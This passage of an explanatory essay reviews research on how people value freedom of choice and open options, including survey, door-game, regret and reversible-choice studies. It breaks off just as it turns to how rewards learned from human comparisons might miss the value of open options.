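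(1 − ⅔ε)ᵐ × (ε/3)¹⁵⁻ᵐ

They assigned each person the rule and the value of ε that made the person's answers most probable. For example, someone with 14 matches gets an ε of 0.1. The table groups the rules by what they depend on.

| What the rule mainly depends on | Ranking freedom | Ranking overall value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The number of hospitals | 68% | 16% |
| The best hospital | 11% | 37% |
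| What people with various reasonable tastes would pick | 3% | 16% |
| Something else | 18% | 31% |

Simply counting the options, the rule that Pattanaik and Xu derived from their axioms, best described how 38 percent of respondents ranked freedom. It matched about 14 of their 15 answers on average. For overall value, the most common rule was to rank sets by their best hospital alone, but it described only 14 percent of respondents. Another 12 percent seemed to compare the best hospitals first and count hospitals only to break a tie. If so, they value extra options but would never accept a worse top hospital to get them.

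Most respondents thought that an option can add to freedom even if no reasonable person would pick it. When the extra hospital was bad (60, 60), 64 percent said that it gave Mr. Yellow more freedom, and 55 percent said the same of the very bad one. Far fewer thought that either hospital improved the plan. Many people evidently think that freedom can increase without making anyone better off.

Some respondents used "freedom" differently. When they compared a plan covering one good hospital (80, 80) with a plan covering one worse hospital (60, 60), 42 percent said the first gave more freedom, although neither patient had any choice. They may have meant that the first patient was better off. This would also explain why some people thought removing a very bad hospital from a plan gave patients more freedom.

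The pattern was similar across countries. After adjustment for differences such as age and education, 57 percent of people in Japan and China ranked freedom in line with rules based on the number of hospitals, as did 81 percent in Portugal.

### Do the answers show intrinsic value?

Respondents had nothing at stake, since they neither paid for the extra hospital nor had to choose between hospitals themselves. People may be more generous with options for a stranger than they would be if they had to give something up. Respondents may also have assumed that Mr. Yellow would enjoy having a choice. Because the added hospitals were dominated, guesses about which hospital he would prefer can't explain the answers, but Ferreira and colleagues concede that they can't rule out guesses about whether he likes having a choice. They concluded in the working paper that "people value freedom of choice for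 its own sake", but in the published version they are more cautious and treat the answers mainly as views about what policy should offer other people.

This may explain the contrast with the laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux, who also co-wrote the survey. In that experiment, people judged menus for themselves and valued them below their best item. Fear of choosing badly could explain that result, and it may have affected the survey too. Some respondents may have preferred the smaller plan because Mr. Yellow could end up in the very bad hospital under the larger one.

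The order of the questions is another concern, because everyone answered a question about freedom before judging the plans overall. Ferreira and colleagues put the overall question last so that people could weigh freedom against quality, but this means the survey can't show how many would have thought of freedom unprompted. They asked one group about freedom first and another about the best hospital first. When the freedom question came immediately before the overall question, 52 percent of relevant answers revealed intrinsic value, compared with 44 percent when the hospital question came between them. Part of this gap comes from a difference in the number of relevant answers, since the groups averaged 3.5 and 3.3 revealing answers per person. Ferreira and colleagues consider the results very similar.

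Respondents may also have imagined a use for the extra hospital, such as being closer to Mr. Yellow's home or having a free bed when the others are full. Ferreira and colleagues reply that hardly anyone would go to a hospital rated (20, 30) because it was nearby. This is convincing for the very bad hospital, but not for the one rated (68, 88), where a shorter journey could easily make up for two or three points of quality. Support for the larger plan fell from 41 to 25 percent as the extra hospital got worse, as we would expect if some people had imagined using it, though worry about mistakes could also explain the fall. A bonus that depended only on the number of hospitals would have stayed the same. The quarter of respondents who thought that even the very bad hospital improved the plan are therefore the survey's best evidence for intrinsic value.

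Inattention explains little of the result. About 81 percent of respondents never misidentified the best hospital in four comparisons with an obvious answer. Among these respondents, 46 percent of relevant answers revealed intrinsic value, almost the same share as in the full sample. Respondents were also fairly consistent. Of those who revealed intrinsic value when the extra hospital was very bad, more than 73 percent did so again when it was merely bad.

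### Freedom against happiness and other goods

Another way to measure how much people value freedom is to make them trade it for other things they want. In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014) showed about 4,600 people in the United States pairs of hypothetical options and asked them to choose one from each pair. The two options had different ratings on a few aspects of well-being, such as happiness, health or freedom of choice. The researchers varied the ratings at random so they could estimate how strongly each aspect influenced people's choices. For example, if people usually give up a point of happiness to gain a point of freedom, freedom has the larger estimated influence.

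In the working-paper version, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) list freedom of choice among the aspects that weighed at least as much as happiness and life satisfaction. This shows that people say they want freedom a great deal, but it does not show that they want it for its own sake. Someone with more freedom of choice can usually expect a better job or home, and the survey had no equivalent of the dominated hospital to rule out such benefits.

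The choices were also hypothetical. Benjamin and colleagues' central assumption is that such choices are an unbiased measure of what people prefer, but they write that this is "surely wrong", partly because people favour answers that sound good. They add that abstract questions may draw out the preferences people would like to have, which some consider a better guide to welfare than everyday behaviour.

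Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked people which of two options they would choose and which would give them greater well-being (*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*). The answers usually agreed. Where they differed, how much control people expected to have over their lives was one factor that helped explain their choices. People may therefore want control for more than the happiness they expect from it. But control over one's life is closer to choice autonomy than to having more options, and it can bring practical benefits that a question about happiness doesn't measure.

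## Games in which unused options disappear

Surveys and price lists usually offer people menus that stay the same until they choose, but in daily life people often lose the options they neglect. For example, a student who wants the option of becoming either a programmer or a poet has to keep taking classes in both. *Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) uses this example to introduce a computer game that tests whether people spend too much to keep options they hardly want.

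### The door game

The game has three doors, each leading to a room. A player clicks on a door to enter, and every click inside the room pays a small random sum. Players have a fixed number of clicks, and a click on a door pays nothing, so changing rooms uses up a click that could have earned money. Some players have permanent doors. For the others, every click shrinks the two doors they aren't using by a fifteenth of their original width. One click restores a shrinking door to full size, but a door that a player ignores for 15 clicks disappears for good.

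In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each. Every room paid 3 cents a click on average, but players had to find this out. They changed rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors were permanent and 16.7 times when doors could vanish. They moved most in the first ten clicks when the doors were permanent, and in the next ten when doors could vanish, which was when they first risked losing one.

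The best strategy was to pick any room and stay there. Players with permanent doors earned 8 percent less than they would have with this strategy, and players with vanishing doors earned 14 percent less, so the threat of losing doors accounts for only about 6 percentage points. A popular account on Dan Ariely's website overstates the effect by attributing a 15 percent drop in earnings to players rushing back to disappearing doors. Shin and Ariely add that the lost earnings aren't evidence of irrational behaviour, because players had to try the rooms to learn how much each one paid.

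### Information, practice and a fee

The second experiment tested whether people keep doors open only because they don't know what the rooms pay. If so, telling them should reduce the difference between the two versions of the game. The 105 participants had 50 clicks each, in rooms that paid an average of 6 cents a click. Some got no information about the payments, some played 50 unpaid practice clicks first, and some saw a graph of the three payment patterns and were told that the averages were identical.

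Informed players changed rooms less often overall, but Shin and Ariely found no significant change in the effect of vanishing doors. The six groups averaged fewer than 20 people each, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change. Players who saw the graph also didn't know which pattern belonged to which room, so anyone who preferred steady payments still had a reason to explore.

Shin and Ariely therefore counted visits that taught players almost nothing, in which they entered another room, clicked once and went straight back. Such a visit uses three clicks to see one payment. Players averaged 0.36 such visits with vanishing doors and 0.07 with permanent ones. The difference is significant, but even with vanishing doors there was only about one such visit for every three players.

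Players also kept visiting their least favoured room for longer when doors could vanish, stopping after about 27 clicks, compared with about 10 when doors were permanent. Practice made this difference larger. Shin and Ariely suggest that losing doors in the practice round made people more reluctant to lose them again. They also found that players were four times as likely to give up first on a room they knew less about, and took this as a sign of attachment to the familiar rooms. But people click less in rooms that seem poor, so they would know less about the rooms they had most reason to give up.

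In the third experiment, 86 people had 100 practice clicks before playing for money, and some of them then paid 3 cents each time they changed rooms. Players still moved more often when doors could vanish (13.3 times) than when they could not (5.4). Those who paid the fee moved 6.7 times on average and the others 10.8 times, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Shin and Ariely describe the fee as doubling the cost of a move, but they also list an average payment of 10 cents a click for this experiment, which would mean the fee raised the cost by only 30 percent.

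### Bringing a door back

Players might return to a shrinking door because they want flexibility (continued access to the room) or because they dislike losing the door. Shin and Ariely call the second motive "aversion to loss". They consider it related to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, but simpler because it requires no comparison with gains.

In the fourth experiment, some of the 91 players could click a button to restore a vanished door and enter its room, for a fee of 0, 6 or 30 cents. The rooms now paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average, which gave players a reason to settle on one.

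When restoring a vanished door takes no extra clicks, the player can enter the room with one click whether or not the door has disappeared. A player who only wants access therefore has no reason to hurry back to a shrinking door, but a player who hates to see a door disappear still has one.

| Version of the game | Average changes of room |
| --- | --- |
| Permanent doors | 6.1 |
| Vanishing doors, no return | 12.8 |
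| Vanishing doors, free return | 10.4 |
| Vanishing doors, return for 6 cents | 13.0 |
| Vanishing doors, return for 30 cents | 12.1 |

Players with free return moved significantly more than players with permanent doors, and the fee made no clear difference. If players moved to keep access to the rooms, it should matter whether getting a door back was free or cost 30 cents, about ten clicks' earnings. Shin and Ariely concluded that people keep doors open mainly to avoid the pain of losing them, rather than because they enjoy having options. A positive *b*, the bonus for having options, also can't easily explain why players with free return moved more than those with permanent doors, because all three rooms were one click away in both versions.

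However, each group had only about 18 players. The statistics Shin and Ariely report imply that vanishing doors with free return added somewhere between one and eight moves per player, compared with permanent doors. The full effect of vanishing doors in this experiment was 6.7 moves, so free return may have removed most of it or none of it. Some players may also have forgotten about the button. Shin and Ariely did check, in a separate experiment, whether people were simply reacting to the sight of a shrinking door. Varying how conspicuous the shrinking was made no observable difference.

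### When keeping a worse room pays

*Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014) argues that the original game was very demanding even when no doors disappeared. Players had to estimate each room's average payment from a few random payments, and the three doors suggested that the rooms paid differently. In the fourth experiment, the average payments of the best two rooms differed by half a cent, while single payments typically varied by more than a cent. After ten clicks in each, the worse of the two would still look better about one time in six.

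Exploring also takes more moves when doors can vanish. Shin and Ariely give the example of a player who needs 15 clicks in each room to judge it. The player can do this with two room changes if the doors are permanent, but needs at least six if doors can vanish, because the other rooms must be kept available.

Suppose a player has 20 clicks left in a room that they know pays 5 on average. Another room seems to pay 4, and its door is about to vanish. The player is unsure about the 4 and thinks the true average is equally likely to be 1 or 7. To keep the example simple, suppose one click inside would settle the question. Staying put earns 20 × 5 = 100. A visit uses one click on the door. If the room turns out to pay 7, the player stays and earns 19 × 7 = 133. If it pays 1, the player collects 1, uses another click to go back and earns 17 × 5 = 85, for a total of 86. The visit is therefore worth

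½ × 133 + ½ × 86 = 109.5

which is 9.5 more than staying. With *n* clicks left, the gain is *n* − 10.5, so the visit pays off only if the player has at least 11 clicks left. The gain of 1 per remaining click is the option value from Fisher's formula, E[max] − max[E] = 6 − 5, and the 10.5 is the cost of finding out.

If the player is sure that the other room averages 4, a visit can't raise the player's total, however many clicks are left. With 20 left, visiting for one click and coming back earns 4 + 85 = 89, and moving for good earns 19 × 4 = 76. A visit also can't raise the total when a player knows that all rooms have the same average and cares only about that average. So whether it is sensible to return to a poor room depends on how sure the player is of its average.

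### Changing what players can learn or expect

If players keep doors open because they can't tell the rooms apart, they should be more willing to let doors close when the rooms differ more. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, tested this with nine doors, 300 clicks and 32 people. In some games every room averaged 3 points, and in others three rooms averaged 1, three averaged 3 and three averaged 5.

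When unused doors vanished, players kept four to six doors open to the end if the rooms were equally good, but only one to three if some rooms were clearly better. In the equal game, they still switched rooms about four times in the last ten clicks, roughly twice as often as in the other versions. Ejova and colleagues conclude that people have trouble giving up options mainly when the options are hard to tell apart. Each version had only eight players, and they played very differently from one another, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

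Neth and colleagues instead changed what people expected. They had 63 students play slot machines in three imaginary casinos, each with three rooms. The rooms averaged 50, 55 and 60 points in the first casino, and similarly spaced amounts in the next two. The students read rumours that the machines in one casino paid more the longer someone stayed, those in another paid less, and those in the third paid the same. They also read that a machine would reset when they left the room. In fact, the averages never changed.

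In the casino with supposedly steady machines, students changed rooms 5.5 times when the rooms stayed open and 8.9 times when unused rooms could close. The extra 3.4 moves reduced a student's score by about 190 points, roughly 3 percent of expected earnings. The threat of closure had the largest effect in the casino where students expected machines to run down, and where other rooms would have been most useful.

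But the threat also increased switching in the casino where machines supposedly improved with use, even though leaving a room meant losing the improvement. Neth and colleagues suggest that students may not have believed the rumour, or may have learned from experience that no option is certain to stay good. The second explanation is plausible, but it could justify almost any amount of caution.

### What exploration leaves unexplained

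Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018), in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, compared people's choices with those of a computer model that learns from each payment. Their 700 online participants played three games of 50 choices each, with six options that initially averaged between 20 and 80 points. These averages stayed fixed in some versions and drifted in others. In half of the versions, an option vanished after 15 turns without use. Switching options didn't use up a turn. After each payment, the model corrects its estimate of the chosen option by a fraction of the error, as in the usual model of reward learning in the brain. The fraction is close to 1 when the model has little evidence about an option, and falls as evidence accumulates. The model then picks each option with the probability that it is the best one.

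When options were permanent, the model and people made good choices at almost the same rates. When options could vanish, people changed options more often than the model and earned less. They still had three or four of the six options at the end, while the model usually had one or two. By the end of games with fixed averages, people picked one of the two best options 82 percent of the time when options could vanish, compared with 93 to 96 percent when they were permanent.

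Exploration is a weak explanation for this in the games with fixed averages. Payments typically differed from an option's average by only about 6 points, so one or two tries were enough to tell a 20-point option from an 80-point one. People kept fewer options as they gained experience, but never as few as the model did. A player who wrongly expected the averages to change would still have had a reason to keep poor options. The model also doesn't play perfectly, because it doesn't plan ahead or account for the risk that options will disappear.

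Navarro and colleagues also found that as an option's countdown fell, people's tendency to pick it increasingly exceeded the model's. This was true even with 15 to 11 turns left, when there was plenty of time to come back. People seemed to treat the countdown as a rising risk, although it showed exactly when the option would vanish. Exploration alone predicts neither this pattern nor the extra moves Shin and Ariely's players made when they could bring doors back for free.

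But the two explanations overlap. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more*, found that most people try more options when they might lose money than when they might gain it, even if trying costs something. The fear of losing a door could similarly make players search more, so their clicks would reflect both motives.

*When You Choose but Not Lose*, a study of household appliances, avoids this problem because its participants had no payments to learn about. They chose from 14 settings for a washing machine. Those who crossed out the settings they didn't want kept 11.2 on average, while those who circled the ones they wanted chose 7.7, and both groups liked their machines about equally. This supports the idea that people dislike losing options. But people who didn't care about a setting may have left it unmarked, which kept it in the first group and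 dropped it in the second, so indifference could also explain part of the difference.

### Replications and corrections

Several teams have found that people work harder to keep options that might disappear. Besides the studies above, Bonney, Plouffe and Brady (2016), in *Investigations of sales representatives' valuation of options*, adapted the door game and found this tendency stronger in salespeople than in others, especially among those with performance-based pay. None of these studies exactly repeats the original. The steady casino comes closest, since Neth and colleagues rescaled the payments from Shin and Ariely's fourth experiment. But neither they nor Ejova and Navarro's teams let players bring options back, so the main evidence that loss aversion, rather than a desire for flexibility, explains behavior in these games still comes from one experiment with 91 people.

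Duke University's publication record for Shin and Ariely's door-game paper shows no correction. In September 2026, however, a journal retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines that Ariely co-wrote, after other researchers found signs of tampering in its data. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* counts this as his second retraction and lists two further papers with expressions of concern. The door-game paper is not among them, and independent teams have reproduced its basic effect, but the problems with Ariely's other work are another reason to repeat the test with returning doors.

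### Clicks compared with prices

In the door game, the player always makes the choices and starts with the same number of rooms. The game varies only whether unused options disappear and whether the player can get them back. In menu-pricing experiments, researchers ask people what a set of options is worth to them at one moment, and can state the odds. Unlike a price list, the door game shows what people do when they have to act before an option disappears.

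The drawback is that players' beliefs change with every payment, but the computer records only their clicks. Someone who returns to a poor room may be checking whether it is better than it looked, keeping its door from disappearing, or just bored. In the worked example, the same click gains 9.5 points for a player who thinks the room could average 7 and loses 11 for one who is sure it averages 4 and comes straight back. An experimenter could pause the game to ask players what they think each room pays and how likely they are to return, but the questions might change how they play.

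## Regret, and satisfaction with choices that can be changed

A player who lets a door vanish may find out later that its room paid best. Regret is the pain of discovering that another choice would have turned out better, and regret aversion means choosing so as to avoid that pain. (In reward learning, "regret" also means how far a choice falls short of the best one, regardless of how anyone feels about it.) In 1982, David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden set out theories in which people judge an outcome partly by what they would have got if they had chosen differently. In both theories, people anticipate regret when they choose and may give up some money to avoid it.

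### A diner who expects regret

Suppose the diner with two equally likely moods has to order today from the menu {fish, meat}, and feels regret equal to half of any shortfall. If they order fish and turn out to want fish, they get 10. If they turn out to want meat, they get 4 when they could have had 10, and the shortfall of 6 costs them another 3. Ordering fish is therefore worth

½ × 10 + ½ × (4 − 3) = 5.5

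At a restaurant that serves only fish, a diner can't regret not ordering something else, so the meal is worth 7. A diner who can wait until tomorrow to order gets 10 from the longer menu and has nothing to regret. The second dish adds 3 for a diner who can wait and takes away 1.5 from one who can't. Regret also raises the value of being able to wait from 3 to 4.5.

If K is the strength of regret (½ in this example), the value of a menu to someone who must choose now is

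max[E] − K × (E[max] − max[E])

The bracket is Fisher's option value, which is 3 for this diner. Gorji and colleagues' model of health plans has the same form, except that it adds a multiple of option value instead of subtracting it. Before picking a clinic, their participants would learn how many sessions they needed. Uncertainty about tastes therefore makes a longer menu better for people who will learn their taste before choosing, and worse for regretful people who won't. A diner who is certain of wanting fish has an option value of zero, so loses nothing when the restaurant adds meat.

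Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, identified which choices between menus fit this formula. They must satisfy the usual conditions of ordering, continuity and independence, plus a condition Sarver calls dominance. If a diner likes a fish-only menu at least as much as a meat-only menu, then adding meat to a menu that already has fish never improves it. Kreps's axioms require that adding meat never makes a menu worse. Someone who satisfies both conditions values a menu only for its best dish, so they neither want flexibility nor feel regret.

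In Sarver's example, a diner is equally likely to be in either of two moods. Beef is worth 4 in the first mood and 2 in the second, and chicken is worth 1 and 4, so beef averages 3 and chicken 2.5. A diner who must order from a menu with both before knowing their mood will pick beef, but values that menu at 3 − K, with K subtracted for regret. They always prefer a restaurant that serves only beef to one that serves both. They prefer the one that serves both to one that serves only chicken if K is below ½, because the regret is then smaller than beef's advantage in average value.

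Regret doesn't change what this diner orders, because when regret is proportional to the shortfall, the dish with the highest average value also brings the least regret on average. Only the choice of restaurant shows that the diner feels regret, and it doesn't show how strongly. For example, a second diner might have a middling mood half the time, in which beef is worth 3 and chicken 2.5, and otherwise have one of the original moods. This diner makes a regrettable order half as often, but if they feel regret twice as strongly, they rank all menus the same way as the first. Sarver also shows that if the strength of regret can vary with the mood, choices between menus can't separate regret from some forms of temptation.

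A diner who books the fish restaurant and then wants meat might also regret not booking the restaurant that serves both. If that regret is also half the shortfall, and diners order tomorrow, the fish restaurant is worth only 5.5 and the other is still worth 10, so the diner would pay up to 4.5 for the second dish. Regret about the booking makes people want longer menus, while regret about the order makes them want shorter ones. Sarver's method detects regret about the order only relative to regret about the booking. If a diner who must order early feels both at half the shortfall, their choices between restaurants will look like those of someone whose regret about the order is a third of the shortfall.

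### Preferences that run in a circle

Loomes and Sugden made the stronger assumption that one large shortfall hurts more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. This leads to predictions that ordinary theories of choice don't make. Suppose a machine shows red, blue or green with equal chance, and a person chooses between these bets two at a time.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
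| A | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| B | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| C | £30 | £10 | £20 |

Each bet offers the same three prizes with the same chances. Compared with B, bet A pays £10 less on red and on blue, and £20 more on green. If one gap of £20 matters more than two gaps of £10, the person prefers A to B. By the same reasoning they prefer B to C, and C to A, so their preferences form a cycle. *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (Loomes and Sugden, 1987) develops a version of the theory for choices among more than two options. In this version, a trader cannot keep someone swapping bets endlessly or take all their money by charging a fee for each swap.

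The theory also predicts that choices depend on which prizes occur together. Early experiments seemed to confirm this, but the way experimenters displayed the bets may have produced the effect. A table that shows a 40 percent chance of £10 as two columns of 20 percent can make the bet look better without changing it. Experimenters often split columns this way to vary which prizes occur together. Starmer and Sugden reported in 1993 that such splitting explained much of the apparent support for regret theory. Thirty years later, Moritz Loewenfeld and Jiakun Zheng tested a rival account called salience theory, which makes the same kind of prediction. Once they controlled for splitting, they found no consistent sign that people cared which prizes occurred together.

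These results count against the idea that large shortfalls hurt disproportionately. They don't show whether people feel regret or try to avoid it, because when regret is proportional to the shortfall, as in Sarver's model, preferences never form a cycle and the way prizes are matched doesn't affect which bet a person takes.

### Finding out what one gave up

People can only regret a missed outcome if they learn about it or imagine it. Suppose someone can take £5 for certain or bet on a coin toss for £10 or nothing, and their regret equals half of any amount they missed out on. If the coin is tossed only for those who bet, taking the £5 brings no regret and is worth 5. Betting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (0 − 2.5) = 3.75, because losers know they could have had £5. If everyone sees the coin land, with the same money and odds, those who took the £5 will regret it half the time. Taking the £5 is then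 worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (5 − 2.5) = 3.75, the same as betting.

Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996), in *Consequences of regret aversion*, used this idea to test for regret. They offered people a riskier and a safer gamble that were about equally attractive. Everyone would learn the result of the gamble they picked. Some would also learn the riskier gamble's result even if they didn't pick it, and others would learn the safer one's. People tended to pick the gamble whose result they would see anyway, which kept them from finding out what the other would have paid. This made some groups more cautious and others more daring, so a general dislike of risk can't explain it. Curiosity can't explain it either, because a curious person would pick the other gamble and see both results.

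Zeelenberg and Beattie (1997), in *Consequences of Regret Aversion-2*, found similar effects in investment decisions and in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In a further experiment, learning what they had missed changed how much regret people felt, and this affected their next decision. Inman and Zeelenberg found the same pattern among consumers. More of them chose a risky product when they expected to learn how it turned out whether or not they chose it, and fewer did when they expected to learn this about the less risky product. The effect grew as switching became more expensive, which we would expect if people worry about regret mainly when they are stuck with their choice.

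Varying feedback helps separate motives because the options, the person choosing, and the chance to change one's mind all stay the same, so neither a liking for options nor a liking for choosing would explain any effect. But these experiments show only that expected regret affects which option people take, not how much they value having a second option.

### Photographs that students could exchange

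By the diner's arithmetic, people who can reverse a choice for free should have less to regret. That arithmetic assumes that being able to switch doesn't change how much the diner enjoys each dish. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) tested this assumption with 64 Harvard students who learned to develop black-and-white photographs. Each student took 12 pictures of things that mattered to them at the university, made large prints of two, and rated how much they preferred one to the other. The teacher then asked them to give up one print for an archive in England.

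Students kept one of two prints and gave up the other. Half could change their minds over the next few days, and the teacher promised to phone them before posting the print they had given up. For the rest, the choice was final. In each group, some students predicted how they would feel about the two prints four days later, and others reported how they felt after a few days. The students making predictions expected that being able to swap would make no difference. But students who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the one they had given up, than students who could. The gap was much the same about a week later, when nobody could swap any more, but by then it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

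Only one student asked to swap. Gilbert and Ebert excluded her, along with eight others who had refused to give up a print or had answered too late, which left 25 students who reported how much they actually liked their prints. Students also knew before choosing whether their choice would be final. Those who couldn't change their minds may have chosen more carefully and ended up with a print they liked better.

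A second study with 60 students removed this problem. Each ranked nine art posters and then chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter told them only after they had chosen whether they could exchange the poster within a month. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice had moved their poster up the ranking by 0.7 places on average, while those who could exchange it had hardly moved it. Once again, students who only predicted their rankings expected no effect.

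The poster study is better evidence that an open choice reduces liking, because chance alone decided who could exchange their poster. But the study is small, with 29 students reporting real rankings, and the result only just reached significance. More than a third of all the students had picked the poster they ranked lower, perhaps because they meant it as a gift or already owned the other. The ranking is therefore a rough measure of what they wanted, though this problem affected both groups about equally.

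Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster study to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About 66 percent preferred the version that allowed an exchange, even though students in that version had liked their poster less, and 84 percent thought the average student would prefer it too. Gilbert and Ebert think that people adjust to what they can't change by noticing its good points, but don't foresee doing so. For example, the buyer of a small sports car learns to like its size once it can't be returned, but until then keeps asking whether it is too cramped.

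They also accept that changeable choices are often worth having. People who must pick a job or a home while knowing little about it can correct a bad mistake, and may enjoy knowing that they could. In the diner's case, whether the right to switch is worth having depends on how sure the diner is. Suppose that being able to switch tomorrow for a fee of 2 makes whatever the diner eats worth 1 less. At even odds, a final order is worth 7. A changeable order is worth 9 before the loss of enjoyment and 8 after it, so the diner should still want it. But a diner who is 90 percent sure of wanting fish is better off with a final order, which is worth 9.4, than with a changeable one, which is worth 9.8 − 1 = 8.8.

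### Why an open choice may please less

Later research has focused on why this effect occurs. In *Keeping one's options open*, Bullens and colleagues (2011) found that words related to a decision came to mind more easily while people could still reverse it. In their second experiment, people who had made a reversible decision had less working memory available and felt more regret. The loss of working memory statistically accounted for part of that regret. The researchers conclude that people keep thinking about options that are still open.

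The greater regret is hard to reconcile with the diner calculation, in which free switching removes any shortfall and so any reason for regret. It suggests that people also regret choices while they are still comparing them, before they know which was better. If so, a model that counts only regret over missing a better outcome would overstate the value of reversibility.

*How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014) proposes that reversible decisions make people relatively more concerned with preventing bad outcomes than with pursuing good ones. *Does the option to reverse a decision really make us happy*, a post for general readers on the Leiden Psychology Blog, adds that being able to reverse a choice draws attention to features of the options that lower satisfaction. Both ideas fit Gilbert and Ebert's example of the buyer who keeps looking for faults.

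Bullens and van Harreveld (2016), in *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility*, say that earlier research had "unequivocally" found less satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions. But Bullens (2013) had noted in the thesis *Having second thoughts* that very few studies compared reversible and irreversible decisions. A handful of small experiments can't establish how large the effect is or how often it occurs outside the laboratory, though the direction of their findings may be consistent. Bullens also notes in the thesis that people often don't revise their choice when they can, so many of them experience the psychological drawbacks of an open option without using it.

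People can also feel that a choice is still open when nobody has offered to reverse it. In *Eternal Quest for the Best*, Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2013) had 87 people choose one of five gourmet chocolates to taste. Some saw all five descriptions at once. Others saw them one at a time but could still pick any of the five at the end, so both groups had the same options and information. After tasting, everyone could switch to another flavour for a box they might win, even one they knew only by name. Across this and two further experiments, people who saw options one at a time were less satisfied with their choice and less committed to it. Mogilner and colleagues attribute this to hope, because people who see options in sequence imagine that a better one may be coming. Regret is a less likely explanation in the chocolate experiment, because no one lost the options they had passed over.

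An unused option may affect performance as well as satisfaction. Gneezy and colleagues (2023) found that people performed worse when they were given a second, optional task. If thinking about the optional task uses up attention, as Bullens and colleagues' results suggest, an option can make the outcome worse even when the person doesn't use it. This harm reduces the option's instrumental value, so someone who pays to remove the option doesn't necessarily dislike having choices for its own sake.

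### When more options put people off

In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that shoppers at a food store were more likely to stop at a display of 24 jams than at one of 6, but only about 3 percent of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with about 30 percent at the small one. In another of their experiments, people chose a chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those who chose from 30 found choosing more enjoyable, but were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked. Both experiments are well-known examples of choice overload.

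Regret is one explanation for why more options can leave people worse off. A person who picks almost blindly from a long list will probably miss something better, and the longer the list, the better the best missed option tends to be. Irons and Hepburn (2007), in *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, added regret to three models of people searching among options. Beyond a certain number of options, each additional one lowered the welfare of people who feel regret.

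This still doesn't explain why shoppers leave with nothing, since they might regret that too. Buturak and Evren (2017), in *Choice overload and asymmetric regret*, suppose that people don't expect to regret the default, which for a shopper is buying nothing. Under this assumption, a diner who must order early, and for whom an evening at home is worth 6, would go out to a restaurant that serves only fish, which is worth 7. If the restaurant added meat, the diner would stay at home, because choosing between the two dishes is worth only 5.5.

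Two reasons besides regret could explain why people prefer fewer options. They may infer from a short list that someone has already picked out the good options, and a short list takes less effort to study. Salgado (2006), in *Choosing to Have Less Choice*, compared these two reasons in a laboratory experiment and found strong support for both. The preference for smaller sets persisted as participants gained experience with the task.

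Choice overload now looks much less general than the jam study suggested. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero. But the results varied widely, and longer lists helped in some experiments and hurt in others. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman looked for conditions that could explain the variation. They found more overload when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or they wanted to decide with as little effort as possible.

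The role of unclear preferences fits the regret formula, in which an extra dish adds no regret for a diner who is sure what they want. Evidence about the difficulty of choosing is less secure. Psychologists had argued that people put off choosing when the options involve hard trade-offs, but *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2023) reports 40 large replications, with a total of 26,703 participants, that cast doubt on this. The replications concern how difficult a choice is rather than how many options there are, so they weaken one explanation for choice overload without refuting the effect itself.

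### Asking before and asking afterwards

The photography and chocolate experiments suggest that people can want an open option beforehand and be less pleased with their choice afterwards. Part of the gap comes from bad forecasting, since Gilbert and Ebert's students didn't expect the chance to swap to affect them. But even a perfect forecaster's preference and later rating could differ, because they would choose an arrangement by considering every mood they might be in, then rate it in only one of those moods.

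The table uses the earlier example of a diner who orders fish today at even odds. In the changeable arrangement, the diner can switch to meat tomorrow for a fee of 2, but having the right to switch lowers the value of any dish by 1. In the other arrangement, the order is final.

| | Changeable order | Final order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value the diner expects if they don't foresee the loss of enjoyment | 9 | 7 |
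| Value the diner expects if they do foresee it | 8 | 7 |
| Result on a fish day, when the diner keeps the fish | 9 | 10 |
| Result on a meat day, when the diner would switch if they could | 7 | 4 |

A diner with correct expectations would pay up to 1 for the changeable order. Yet if a researcher asks only diners who kept their fish on a fish day, those with a final order will be happier, at 10 against 9. The right to switch helps on meat days, which this comparison leaves out. Similarly, Gilbert and Ebert excluded the only student who swapped photographs, so their comparison shows how much the open option lowered satisfaction among people who didn't use it.

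The wording of the later question matters too. A rating of the fish measures how much the diner likes the fish, but not any pleasure in having been free to switch. Two days after the darkroom session, Gilbert and Ebert also asked students whether they were glad to be in their own group or wished they were in the other. Students who could swap liked their prints less by then, but were about as content with their situation as students who couldn't. Gilbert and Ebert take this to suggest that students hadn't noticed the effect on their liking. The students may also have valued the chance to swap enough to make up for liking their prints less, and 24 answers are too few to distinguish these explanations.

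## What a learned reward can and cannot express about open options

Developers who train an AI system on human judgements usually ask people to compare two things that happened, and each comparison is made by one person in one mood. A reward fitted to these comparisons can miss the value of an open option because it averages over moods that the data don't record, or because it scores only what people did and got, not what they could have done instead.

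### Averaging over moods

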